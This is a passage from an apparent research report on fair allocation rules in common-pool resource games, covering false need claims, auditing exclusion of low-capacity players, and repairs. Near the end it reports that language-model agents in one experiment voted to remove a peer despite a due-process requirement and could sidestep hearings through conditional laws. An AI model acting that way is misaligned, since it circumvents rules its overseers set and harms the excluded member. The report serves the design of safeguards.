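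Both results fit a standard of contributing in proportion to the most one can give. This is encouraging for rules based on effort, but the experimenters set these limits and announced them to everyone, so no player had to persuade others that they had expenses. There were also only 11 groups in each of these conditions.

Players agreed less when they benefited unequally. The member with the higher return expected equal contributions, while the others expected that member to give about twice as much as they did. In a questionnaire, students who had not played also disagreed about what was fair in unequal groups. But Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, formed some groups whose members agreed about fair contributions and others whose members disagreed, and found that groups could cooperate despite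 disagreeing.

Differences in productivity can give a planner a reason to favour skilled people. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, derived a condition for full cooperation in a repeated game with n players. If player i has endowment eᵢ and productivity rᵢ, and the game continues after each round with probability δ, everyone can sustain full contributions only if, for each player with an endowment,

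(δ/n) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) · eᵢ

A player has reason to cooperate when what they can expect from the others' future cooperation outweighs what they gain now by withholding. If one person has nearly everything, the others cannot offer enough to make that person cooperate. But when players differ in productivity, moderate inequality can help. With two players whose productivities are 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 2.2 times the other's endowment. A planner that maximises the group's total might therefore give less to an unskilled person who is already making a full effort.

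People's idea of a fair contribution also changed with productivity. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, richer players who were also more productive than their partner usually matched the share that their partner gave. Richer players who were less productive often matched only the amount.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with more than 1,600 people. In the two-player games, each pair received 48 coins a round, split equally or 36 to 12. When the public good grew steadily with contributions, pairs gave about 70% of their coins if the richer player was also more productive, but about 55% if the richer player was less productive. In groups of four, contributions were similar in the two cases. In pairs with unequal endowments, richer players gave more coins but a smaller share of what they had.

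To find out which standard might explain this behaviour, Wang and colleagues simulated players who cared about their payoff π and disliked two kinds of inequality:

u = π − β · |c₁ − c₂| / max(e₁, e₂) − γ · |c₁/e₁ − c₂/e₂|

Here c is a player's contribution, β measures dislike of unequal amounts, and γ measures dislike of unequal shares. The best match had β = 0 and γ = 14, so it required only a preference for equal shares. This is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the two values to fit the average surplus in five treatments.

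In a second kind of game, players received a reward only if their contributions reached a threshold. Many combinations of β and γ fitted about equally well, and all included some dislike of both kinds of inequality. Groups with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often, especially in the first rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that players disagreed about who should give how much. If they are right, announcing a standard in advance may help when a resource collapses below some level.

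People can apply the wrong standard simply because they don't know who is poor. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, gave players incomes that reflected the US distribution. When players couldn't see one another's incomes, they punished the poor for contributing small amounts and rewarded the rich for contributing large ones. Once they could see incomes, they punished the rich for giving a small percentage of their income and rewarded the poor for giving a large one.

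This matters for systems that learn norms from recorded punishments, such as the classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues trained. If the people in the recordings could not see each other's incomes, the system would probably learn that poor people deserve punishment. Adding income to its inputs later would not correct this, because the people who punished others did not have that information.

Revealing who is poor can also do harm. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, an experiment with 1,080 people, participants cooperated more with wealthier partners and were more likely to seek them out. Someone with little to give can therefore lose connections without doing anything others consider wrong.

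### When people can pretend to have less

A planner often cannot tell how much people are able to contribute, because it may not know who is ill, supports relatives or has savings elsewhere. Any allowance for needs then rewards people who invent them. Under the equal-effort standard in the table above, a player with no needs who successfully claims to need 20 units keeps 26.2 a round instead of 14.3. Under equal sacrifice, the same lie lets the player keep 29.3.

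A stricter allowance would let claimants keep their 20 units but require them to return everything else. This would reduce the gain from lying to 5.7 units a round, but leave honest claimants with nothing beyond those 20 units.

The pool can support one such claimant, honest or not. If the planner makes equal offers and the other three players return 80%, the group keeps 50 units in the first round, less than the 57.1 that a full pool can supply. With two claimants, the group keeps 60, and the pool shrinks to about 60 units within ten rounds. That is only 15 per player, so neither claimant can keep 20. One person's false claim can therefore deprive another of an allowance they need.

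Making resources visible can limit cheating. *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* describes three experiments on an arrangement in which people should ask for help only when they need it and give it when they can. Participants were more likely to break these rules when others could not see their resources.

But disclosure exposes people to embarrassment and exploitation. If the planner keeps the information confidential, players who can punish one another may punish the poor for giving little. As a compromise, the planner could publish each person's effort without the income or needs behind it, but players would have to trust the planner's calculation.

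The planner could also check claims. Suppose it checks each claimant with probability a per round and excludes those whose claims are false for three rounds. Over a long game, a liar under the strict allowance keeps an average of

20 / (1 + 3a)

units a round, compared with 14.3 for an honest player without needs. Lying stops paying once a is above 13%, if the check always catches liars.

Honest claimants suffer if the check is inaccurate. If it wrongly rejects one genuine claim in ten, a person who makes five genuine claims over forty rounds has about a 41% chance of being excluded at least once. Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rate before any exclusion would reduce that to about 5%. But if both checks rely on the same faulty records, the second adds little protection.

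A planner can learn something from behaviour by varying its offers. Someone who must keep 20 units returns 20 out of 40 and 80 out of 100, while someone who habitually keeps 40% returns 24 and 60. Comparing the returns can rule out some explanations, but a careful liar can copy the first pattern. The damage is then limited, because the liar has to return everything above 20 units, even from a large offer.

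Estimating capacity from past contributions is riskier. Zhang and colleagues' tax planner did this. People who knew how such a planner worked could contribute less at first so that it would underestimate their capacity. If the planner instead used each person's highest past contribution, one generous round could permanently raise its estimate, giving people a reason never to be generous.

Another option is to provide help that is useful mainly to people who need it. A planner might supply medicine or a wheelchair instead of letting people keep extra units. Fewer people would gain by lying, unless they could resell what they got. This works less well for food or rent, which everyone has to pay for.

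None of these methods will judge every claim correctly, so a planner has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Accepting a false claim under the strict allowance gives someone 5.7 units too many, while rejecting a true one can deprive a person of the 20 units they live on. If the planner counts every unit equally, it should accept a claim that has more than a 22% chance of being true. Giving extra weight to basic needs would lower that threshold. But accepting doubtful claims would attract more false ones, so the planner would have to keep re-estimating how many are true.

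Training a planner on the existing pool-game data would not prepare it for people who pretend to have needs. Nobody in those games could gain by pretending, so virtual players that imitate them would not pretend either. The planner might then learn an allowance that works well in simulation but that real people soon exploit. To avoid this, researchers would need to record games in which some players have private needs and others can falsely claim to have them.

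## Testing whether a rule treats low-capacity participants fairly

A rule can treat people unfairly because of their capacity even when capacity is not one of its inputs. The proportional rule used only offers and returns, and it still drove out the player who had to keep 20 units. An auditor can test for this by varying how much players can contribute while keeping their effort the same. If the rule then excludes low-capacity players more often or for longer, the difference comes from their capacity.

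The steps, in order, are:

1. State what limits a person's contribution in this setting, and which differences in treatment would count as unfair.
2. Build simulated players who differ in capacity but make the same effort.
3. Run the rule on groups that mix them, with one low-capacity player and then with several.
4. Compare exclusion rates, wrongful exclusions, time to re-entry and the share of players never readmitted.
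5. Replay single games with one player's capacity changed and everything else the same.
6. Repeat all this with a scarcer resource, with less generous companions and after an accidental defection.
7. Confirm the main results with people.

### Players who differ only in capacity

In the pool game, a participant's capacity is what remains of an offer after covering necessities. In other settings, the limit might be working hours, skill or an unreliable internet connection.

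The pool game's virtual players predict what fraction of an offer a person would return. A tester can give a player a need of 20 units by applying that fraction to the player's capacity instead of the offer. If the predicted fraction is 80% and the offer is 50 units, a player without needs returns 40. A player with the need has a capacity of 30 and returns 24, which is also an effort of 80%.

The network also receives everyone's previous returns, so its input would include the 24, and it might continue as if it had chosen to give less. The tester should therefore give this network the return it would have made without the need, and give the planner and the other players the real one.

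This method assumes that people with needs respond to offers the way everyone else does. But when their offers shrink, they might get discouraged or try harder. The virtual players were trained on games in which everyone could return their whole offer, so simulations built on those games can't test this assumption.

The tester also has to work out what results a fair rule would produce, because chance and legitimate differences can look like bias. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) describes audits of simulated cities whose decisions were fair. When the auditor's model of a fair city left out a harmless kind of variation, the audit wrongly flagged 11.0% of cities at a sample size of 400 and 21.4% at 1,600, so more data made the error more common. With an accurate model, it flagged about 5% at both sizes. In the pool game, a tester could avoid this error by running the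 same groups under a rule that has access to participants' capacity and follows the chosen standard of fairness, and using those results as the baseline.

### What to compare

To compare exclusion rates at equal effort, the tester takes low-capacity and other players who made about the same effort and calculates the share of each group that the rule excluded. The wrongful exclusion rate is the share of players excluded even though they were contributing all they could, out of all players who were doing so. For each group, the tester should also calculate how long excluded players took to re-enter and what share were never readmitted.

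The pool-game study's definition of exclusion, an offer below 1 unit, doesn't work for a player with needs. Someone who needs 20 units and gets 15 would count as active, although they cannot meet their needs and have nothing to return. The tester should count a player as excluded whenever their capacity is below 1 unit, which for this player means any offer below 21.

Effort, measured as a share of capacity, is undefined when capacity is zero. A program that records it as 0% would count every excluded player as a defector. To judge whether an exclusion was wrongful, the tester should use the last few rounds in which the player could still contribute.

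### Replaying a game with one change

A tester can replay a simulated game with the same random events, changing only one player's need from 20 units to 0, to see whether that player would have stayed in with more capacity. Averages over many games can't show this.

Starting both runs from the same random seed is usually not enough to isolate the effect of a change in capacity. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that a simulation normally draws its random numbers from one long sequence. If an excluded player makes no decision, the program skips a draw, and every later event gets a different number than it did in the other run. The other players may then behave differently by chance, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to the change in capacity.

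Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "player 3, round 12", so that the same event gets the same number in both runs. In the pool game, only the virtual players need such labels, because the trained planner always makes the same offers given the same history. A useful check is a placebo run, in which the tester adds a random draw that affects nothing. If any result changes, some events are no longer getting the same numbers in both runs.

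Shared random numbers also reduce noise. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes 256 replays in which the researchers deleted one simulated firefighter's action. In 196 of them, the estimated effect of the action was the same for every set of shared random draws. (Some of those actions had no effect in the first place.)

The tester must also decide whether the other players may react. Keeping their behaviour fixed isolates the effect of the rule, while letting them respond to the changed player shows the full effect of capacity, including any discouragement they feel when they see someone returning less. Both versions are worth running. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that changing one factor in a replay of this kind doesn't prove cause by itself. The tester still needs to repeat the runs and state what else could differ.

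### The player who needs 20 units, in different company

The interpolating rule shares the pool equally when it is full and almost proportionally when it is not. Suppose the player with needs always returns everything above 20 units. If the other three return 80% of their offers, the group returns 150 units in the first round. That is enough to refill the pool to 200, so the rule offers everyone 50 units in every round and passes the test.

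If the other three return 70%, the group returns only 135 units and the pool refills to 189. The rule then becomes partly proportional, and the player's offers start to fall:

| Round | Pool | Offer to player with needs | That player returns | Offer to each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 189 | 43.5 | 23.5 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 175.5 | 33.5 | 13.5 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 158.1 | 19.1 | 0 | 46.3 |
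| 5 | 136.2 | less than 0.01 | 0 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 133.5 | less than 0.01 | 0 | 44.5 |

From then on the pool shrinks by 2% a round and never refills, so the player never re-enters. The rule excludes the one player who was giving everything they could and keeps the other three, although each of them returns slightly less than the 71.4% needed to sustain the pool.

A replay confirms the cause. If the same player has no needs and still makes a full effort, they return all 50 units, so the pool stays full and the rule offers them 50 units in every round.

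The result depends on the company in other ways too:

| The other three players | What happens to the player who needs 20 units |
|---|---|
| Return 80% | Offers stay at 50 |
| Return 80%, but the player once returns 0 by accident | Cannot contribute for two rounds, then recovers |
| Return 80%, and the pool starts at 150 | Cannot contribute in rounds 3 to 5, then recovers |
| Two return 80%, and the third also needs 20 units | Both are out from round 5 and never re-enter |
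| Return 76% | Offers stay at 50 |
| Return 76%, but the player once returns 0 by accident | Never contributes again, with offers of about 11 |
| Return 75% | Out from round 9, with offers that settle at about 9 |
| Return 70% | Out from round 4, with offers that fall to almost nothing |

(These figures allow players to return fractions of a unit. Rounding could tip the closest cases either way.)

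The pool stays full only if the other three return at least 75.2%. Just above that level, the rule seems fair until a mistake occurs. If the other three return 76%, a single mistake permanently excludes the player, because the pool settles at about 187 units, where the rule offers too little to live on. A test that always started from a full pool and included no mistakes would miss this. So would a test that used the 1-unit definition, because the rule offers the player less than 1 unit for only one round after the mistake.

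Scarcity does temporary harm even when the companions are generous. If the pool starts at 150 units and the companions return 80%, the player receives about 50 units less than they need to live on in rounds 3 to 5, and the offer is back to 50 by round 8.

An auditor should therefore report the conditions along with the verdict. The interpolating rule is fair to a single low-capacity player whose companions return 80%, but this does not hold for all low-capacity players.

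### How many groups the comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a rule that excludes 5% of ordinary players excludes 10% of low-capacity ones. With rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of independent observations in each arm is

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 in the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. In this case n is about 430. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer observations. *A cluster-randomised clinical trial comparing two cardiovascular health education strategies* reports a calculated sample size of 391 children per arm for a planned comparison of 40% and 50% rates, close to the 385 that this formula gives.

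Players in the same group are not independent, because each one's return affects everyone's offers. If each group has one low-capacity player, the tester needs about 430 groups per arm. Measuring several players in each group helps less than it seems to. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the correction, which multiplies the required number of people by

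D = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of people measured per group, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With four players per group and a correlation of 0.5, D is 2.5. The tester then needs about 1,080 players per arm, in 270 groups, rather than the 108 groups you would get by dividing 430 by four.

Koster and colleagues' experiments with people had 40 or 80 groups per rule, enough to find large differences in surplus. But with one low-capacity player per group, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% would be only about 13% with 40 groups and 23% with 80. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 5%, the other rate would have to be about 27% with 40 groups, or 19% with 80.

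Testing 430 groups of four in each of two arms would take about 3,440 people, fewer than the 4,952 in Koster and colleagues' final dataset. They paid participants about £15 an hour for sessions of 15 to 35 minutes, so payments at that rate would total between £13,000 and £30,000.

Simulation takes far fewer resources, and replays need fewer games. If every player whom the rule excluded at full capacity was also excluded at low capacity, about 160 pairs of replayed games would be enough to distinguish a 10% exclusion rate at low capacity from a 5% rate at full capacity.

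The result should be pass, fail or undecided. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) shows what can happen without an undecided verdict. It repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower precision. The pass mark was a gap of 0.05. Of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

### Confirming the result with people

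A new pool-game experiment could assign living costs to one randomly chosen player in each treatment group and to nobody in the comparison groups. The program would take 20 units from each offer to that player before they decided what to return, and those units would not count towards their bonus. The experimenter would know everyone's capacity exactly, and random assignment would ensure that nothing else differed systematically.

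Experimenters could tell half the groups which players have costs and not tell the other half. If the other players return more when they know, disclosure might keep the pool full and prevent the exclusion. But if they resent a player who returns less, they might cut their own returns, and the interpolating rule would then exclude that player sooner.

### Results that look fair when the rule is not

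A low Gini coefficient is weak evidence of fairness because it can also occur when the resource has collapsed, as usually happened under the pool game's equal rule. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every training method produced high equality in an apple-gathering game, including methods whose agents had left almost no apples on the map by the end.

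The coefficient can also stay low when a player is excluded but the pool survives. Over 40 rounds, it is 0.15 in the worked example where the others return 80% and the player with needs always gets 50 units. It rises only to 0.19 where the others return 70% and that player sits out almost the whole game. People playing under the first trained planner had a coefficient just over 0.2, so both games would look good on this measure.

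Rare but permanent exclusions barely change an average taken over many games. In the 70% game, an average of 3.1 out of 4 players are active by the 1-unit definition. If one game in 20 goes this way and all four players stay active in the others, the overall average is 3.96.

The result also depends on which ratio the tester uses. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate is treated as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule as a general convention in fairness research. Suppose a tester applies it to the share of players who keep their place. If 95% of ordinary players and 90% of low-capacity players stay in, the ratio is 0.95, so the cooperation rule passes easily even though it excludes low-capacity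 players twice as often. It would still pass if it excluded 24% of them.

Finding no exclusions in a test doesn't prove that a rule is fair to low-capacity players. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three" used in drug-safety research: if none of n patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A rule that excludes none of 40 low-capacity players could therefore have an exclusion rate of up to 7.5%, and it would take 300 players with no exclusions to lower that limit to 1%. The calculation applies separately to each subgroup. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many people they followed, and for how long.

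Discarded games can also change the result. Suppose a tester starts 400 games with one low-capacity player each and discards 40 because somebody dropped out, about the same share as in the pool-game study. If the tester finds 18 exclusions in the remaining 360 games, or 5%, the rate across all 400 could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the discarded games would have had exclusions. Exclusion may also cause dropouts, because an excluded player has nothing to do. The tester should report dropouts for each rule and each kind of player, and give this range beside the main result.

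Without demographic data, which the pool-game study lacked, researchers can miss unequal treatment of whole groups. A new study could record only the few facts most likely to affect capacity in its setting, such as connection quality, interruptions or income.

A close match between virtual and real players shows only that the simulation works for people like those in the data, and nobody in the pool game's data had low capacity.

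### Methods from research on algorithmic fairness

An auditor can adapt fairness tests developed for loans, medical care and policing. One of them, counterfactual fairness, checks whether a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to sequences of decisions. At every step, changing the person's group while keeping past decisions and chance events the same must not change the probability of any decision.

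By this standard, the interpolating rule fails in the second round of the 70% game, where it offers the player 43.5 units but would have offered 50 if the player had no needs. It passes in every round of the 80% game. Because the definition holds past offers fixed, it covers only one decision at a time. Exclusion in the pool game builds up over several rounds, so the auditor also needs a replay in which the offers can change.

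The paper's motivating example is a programme to reduce opioid misuse, in which a learned policy chose each week between automated calls and a call from a counsellor. Hiding patients' ethnicity from such a policy would not be enough to make it fair. Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, so a policy that relies on reported pain could give them fewer calls from a counsellor. The method therefore estimates what a patient's record would have been in another group, which cannot be observed. It assumes that the patient would keep the same rank, so someone at the 70th percentile of their own group would get the value at the 70th percentile of the other group, among people with a comparable history.

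A rule also fails counterfactual fairness if it treats someone better because of the trait being tested, for example by offering them more because they have higher living costs. The test therefore suits traits that should make no difference, such as ethnicity. It is suitable for testing how a rule treats need only if the designer has decided that need should not affect the outcome.

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) divides a long-term gap between groups into a direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect, and a spurious part that comes from other differences between the groups. The interpolating rule has no direct effect because it has no information about needs. All the harm is delayed, arising when the player returns less and later offers fall. An audit that checked only whether the rule uses capacity would miss this harm.

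*Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that among people who have made similar effort, the chance of each outcome should not depend on their group. This is the same principle as comparing exclusion rates at equal effort, but the paper measures effort by how a person's record changes over time, weighted by disadvantages outside the person's control. In the 70% game, the player's returns fall from 30 to 23.5 and then 13.5. A measure based on that trend would show negative effort, and extra weight for disadvantage would make it more negative, even though the player gave everything they could each time. The measure works better for records that the rule does not control.

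*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) instead compares how much more the rejected applicants in each group would have to do to get a loan. In the pool game, a tester could measure the effort a player needs to keep their place. When the other three return 70%, the fourth must return 37.9 units in the first round to keep the pool full, which is an effort of 76% for someone without needs and 126% for the player who needs 20 units. That player could not have kept their full offer with any possible effort, which is a clearer sign of unfairness than any difference in averages.

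*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) provides a ready-made method for the repeated tests in step 6. It simulates a system many times under different settings and measures how much unfairness grows over time. In the policing simulation, the gap between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average, because officers found more crime wherever the model sent them, and the model then sent more officers there.

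They record both the average and the largest increase in unfairness since the start. In the 70% pool game, everyone gets the same offer in the first round, so checking only that round would show perfect equality. But the gap between the player with needs and each of the others averages 18.3 units over the first five rounds and reaches 45.4 by round 5.

The method also ranks the settings by how much they affect fairness, and usually only a few matter. In the loan simulation, the type of lender accounted for 77% of the variation. Surprisingly, unfairness increased less with a lender that simply maximised its own utility than with one designed to give creditworthy applicants in both groups the same chance of approval. The study measured unfairness by the gap in overall approval rates, which the second lender was not designed to equalise. Still, the result suggests that a fairness constraint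 on each decision may not produce fairness in the long run.

An auditor could use the same approach to vary the companions' generosity, the starting pool, the growth rate and the number of low-capacity players. Testing every combination of ten settings with two values each would take 1,024 configurations, but 12 well-chosen ones cover every pair of values. She and colleagues repeat each configuration until the 95% margin of error is at most 5% of the average. For an exclusion rate of 5%, that would take about 29,000 games per configuration, which is feasible only in simulation. For systems with several planners, *MAFE* (2025) provides simulated environments that report fairness measures at every step.

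### When fairness measures conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that among defendants with the same score, equal shares of both groups went on to reoffend. Both claims were right, and mathematicians soon showed that no imperfect score can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

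The same conflict affects exclusion. Suppose 10% of the players in one group are defectors and 30% in another. In each group, the rule excludes 80% of the defectors, and 80% of the players it excludes are defectors. Among 100 players in the first group, it excludes 8 defectors and 2 of the 90 cooperators. Among 100 players in the second, it excludes 24 defectors and 6 of the 70 cooperators. The rule therefore wrongly excludes 2.2% of cooperators in the first group and 8.6% in the second, although it is equally accurate in both by the other two measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula behind this result.

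*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares three standards of fairness. Applied to exclusion, they require a rule to exclude equal shares of both groups, to make mistakes at equal rates in both, and to make exclusions that are equally likely to be deserved in both. When the groups defect at different rates, no rule can meet any two of these standards unless it is perfect or its decisions are unrelated to who defects. The paper also proves that no finite list of such criteria can certify fairness if the groups' data differ, because a rule can meet every criterion on the list and still violate another.

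The conflict is often milder in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers accepted small disparities and found many models that came close to meeting conflicting standards at once. An auditor should therefore set a tolerance for each measure rather than give up on all but one.

The main measure should depend on what a mistake does to the person affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and equal rates of false alarms for a decision to detain someone. Exclusion from a resource that people live on is closer to detention, so wrongful exclusion should be the main measure. If the rule only triggers a warning or a request for more evidence, the share of defectors it misses matters more.

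Equal wrongful exclusion rates are not enough, because a rule could achieve them by wrongly excluding more people from the better-treated group. The auditor should also set a maximum rate for every group, and a separate limit on how many players never get back in. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that the choice of fairness measure should account for the law, the interests of the people affected and what they consider fair. Whoever chooses the measure should do so before the test, because almost any rule will pass at least one measure if there are enough to pick from.

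## Repairing a rule that fails, and what each repair costs

The interpolating rule kept the player who needs 20 units a round when the other three returned 80% of their offers, but excluded that player when the others returned 70%. A designer can change a rule to keep such a player in, but every change leaves someone worse off, and players can exploit most of these changes.

### The price of keeping one player in

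A full pool supplies 57.1 units a round however many people share it. If the player with needs stays and keeps 20, the other three keep about 12.4 each. That is about 6.7 units, or 35%, less than the 19.0 each would keep if the planner excluded that player. With that player included, the other three must also return at least 75.2% of their offers to keep the pool full, because the player with needs returns only 30 units out of 50.

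The fourth player's needs account for only 1.9 units of what each of the others gives up, since everyone would keep 14.3 units if that player had no needs. Each would gain the remaining 4.8 units by taking over an ordinary member's share.

The price rises quickly with the number of people who need 20 units:

| Players who need 20 units | Each other player keeps if everyone stays | Each other player keeps if those with needs are out | Share of offers the others must return if everyone stays |
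|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 19.0 | 75.2% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 28.6 | 82.9% |
| 3 | impossible | 57.1 | more than 100% |

Some members could reasonably object. One who needs 13 units would fall short on 12.4, and could argue that the rule meets one person's needs at the expense of another's. A member without needs could argue that society at large should support someone who is ill, rather than the three people who happen to share a pool with them. The objection that inclusion wastes resources is weaker, since the four players' total is 57.1 units either way. Someone who did not know which of the four they would be could expect 14.3 units under both policies, but exclusion would give them a one-in-four chance of getting nothing.

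How much a repair takes from the other members also depends on how much the pool can hold. In the network game of Oin and colleagues, a local pool can hold at most 50 units for each cooperating member, multiplied by the share of members who cooperate. A five-member pool can therefore hold 250 units if all five cooperate, but only 160 if one cannot. Helping a poor member keep contributing can then benefit the others, and the simple rule that did this kept average wealth close to the best possible. A designer should find out whether the group's resource has this kind of limit before debating who should give something up to include poor members.

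### Limiting how long an exclusion lasts

The simplest repair is a counter that ends every exclusion after a fixed number of rounds. This limits the harm to people excluded by mistake, but if the limit is too short, defecting earns more than cooperating. A player who repeatedly keeps 50 units and then sits out k rounds averages 50/(k + 1) units a round. That is 16.7 with a two-round limit, more than the 14.3 from cooperating, but only 12.5 with a three-round limit.

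This repair interacts with the previous one because once the group includes a player who keeps 20 units, the others earn only 12.4 by cooperating, so it takes a longer exclusion to deter them. If the game has a 95% chance of continuing after each round, the shortest exclusion that deters them rises from three rounds to four. If the chance is 80%, it rises from five to seven.

Limiting the length of each exclusion doesn't limit the total time a player spends excluded. In Solda and Villeval's experiment, groups with one-round bans excluded people about as much of the time as groups with three-round bans, because they imposed bans more often. A designer could also limit the total, for example to five rounds out of any twenty, but a player who had used up the five could then take freely until the rule could exclude them again. A tester can check for this by running a scripted player that keeps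 everything whenever the rule cannot exclude it, and comparing its earnings with a cooperator's.

Readmitting a player on a fixed date also does more harm when the pool is low. Suppose the pool holds 100 units and the returning player gets 25 and keeps them. If those 25 had gone to players who return 80%, they would have sent back 20, which would have grown to 28.

### A re-entry offer that leaves something to return

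A limit achieves little if the player comes back to an offer too small to contribute from, as happened under some versions of the interpolating rule that Koster and colleagues rejected.

How large the offer must be depends on what the player needs. While the pool is below its ceiling, the proportional rule offers 1.4 units for every unit returned. A player who needs n units and gets an offer of e can return e − n, so the next offer is at least as large only if

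1.4 · (e − n) ≥ e, or e ≥ 3.5n

The re-entry offer must be at least 35 units for a player who needs 10, and 70 for the player who needs 20, which is more than an equal share of a full pool. If the player who needs 20 returns with 50 units, the next offers are 42, 30.8 and 15.1, and they are excluded again. One generous offer can bring a player with no needs back into the game, but the player who needs 20 requires a rule that keeps taking their needs into account.

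Large re-entry offers can also make exclusion worth seeking. A player who keeps 70 units, sits out three rounds and returns to an offer of another 70 averages 17.5 units a round. The exclusion would have to last at least four rounds to bring the average below 14.3.

A designer can reduce the risk by offering 25 units first. If the player returns them all, the next two offers are 35 and 49. An honest player without needs then loses 29 units, about two rounds' surplus, while a dishonest one can take only 25. The same scripted test works here, using a player who contributes just long enough to qualify for full offers and then keeps one of them.

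### Judging effort instead of amount

Suppose the planner makes offers in proportion to effort, meaning the share of capacity each player returned. The player with needs returns their full capacity of 30, and the others return 80% of theirs. The next offers are 58.8 units to the player with needs and 47.1 to each of the others. The group then returns enough to refill the pool, so these offers can continue indefinitely, and nobody falls into a poverty trap.

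The others need to return only 72.9% of their offers under this rule, because the planner sends more units to the person who returns everything above 20. They still end up with at most 12.4 units each if the pool is to stay full, because effort scoring changes who gets the offers but not how much the pool can supply.

If the other three return 70%, this repair fails more gradually than the interpolating rule, but the whole group suffers. The player with needs can contribute until round 14, compared with round 3 under the interpolating rule. By round 15, though, the pool is down to 46 units and that player's offer is below 20. The interpolating rule excluded the player early and left the others with a pool that shrank by only 2% a round. The other three could reasonably object to risking the whole pool to keep one person in, and that person could reply that the pool is failing because the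 other three return too little.

The standard also needs an upper limit on each person's allowance. Someone who needs 49 units and returns 1 is making a full effort, but would leave the others with 2.7 units each. If the group decides that everyone else must be able to keep at least 10 units, it can allow one person at most 27.1.

Players can exploit this repair by claiming needs they don't have, so the planner has to check claims, which costs money and reduces players' privacy. Two warning signs are many claims just below the largest allowance and a rise in claimed needs soon after the limit goes up. Neither proves that a particular player is lying, so they should lead only to a check.

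### A reserve for shortfalls

When the other three return 80%, the group returns 150 units, 7.1 more than it takes to refill the pool. Because the pool is capped, the growth from those extra units is wasted. A planner could set them aside before they grow and add them back when returns are low. When the others return 70%, the group falls 7.9 units short, so savings from ten rounds at 80% would keep the pool full for nine rounds at 70%. While the pool stayed full, the interpolating rule would keep offering everyone 50 units.

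In Rehm's fishery, a shared reserve saved as many groups as lengthy reasoning did, and nearly always without removing anyone. But the experimenter supplied that reserve. Here it comes from three players who return more than necessary and could ask to keep 12.4 units each instead of 10. Their request is reasonable if bad rounds are rare, but the case for keeping a reserve is stronger if an empty pool cannot recover.

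A reserve may also tempt people to contribute less. If it covers the gap, each of the three can return 70% and keep 15 units, and the pool will stay full until the reserve runs out. Experimenters could measure this by showing the size of the reserve to randomly chosen groups and hiding it from others. If groups that can see a large reserve return less, the planner could limit how much the reserve pays out per round, or require it to refill before it pays out again.

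### A warning and a hearing before removal

A hearing lets an accused player show that a return of 0 was a slip, a lost connection or an inability to pay. Suppose the rule wrongly counts 2% of a cooperator's returns as defection, and the game has a 95% chance of continuing each round. If hearings overturn four out of five of these mistakes, the cooperator's expected loss falls from 28% of earnings to 7% under permanent bans, and from 5% to 1% under bans averaging three rounds.

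The drawback of a hearing is that it delays exclusion. If a defector gets a full offer during a one-round hearing and keeps that too, the later exclusion must last seven rounds instead of three to make defection unprofitable. If the planner offers 20 units during the hearing, four rounds are enough. That offer would let even the player with needs get by while someone reviews the case.

Players can treat each warning as permission to defect once. A tester should look for players who stop defecting just after a warning and start again when it expires. Keeping warnings on record for longer would discourage this, but it would also prolong the effect of an honest mistake.

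When the agents are language models, the software should require a hearing before a member is removed. In Rehm's experiment, a note requiring due process made agents less willing to remove a peer, but many still voted to violate the requirement. Ethical concern can't replace the hearing either, because agents reported it in over 90% of votes under every version of the prompt, whether or not they approved the removal. Agents could also avoid a hearing by passing a law that removes members later if some condition is met. The software should therefore require a hearing when such a law is about to remove a particular member, not just when the group passes it.

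### Dropping punishment that changes nothing

Tang and colleagues' method gradually stops punishing a player who does not start defecting less, so a determined free rider can escape most fines by never improving.

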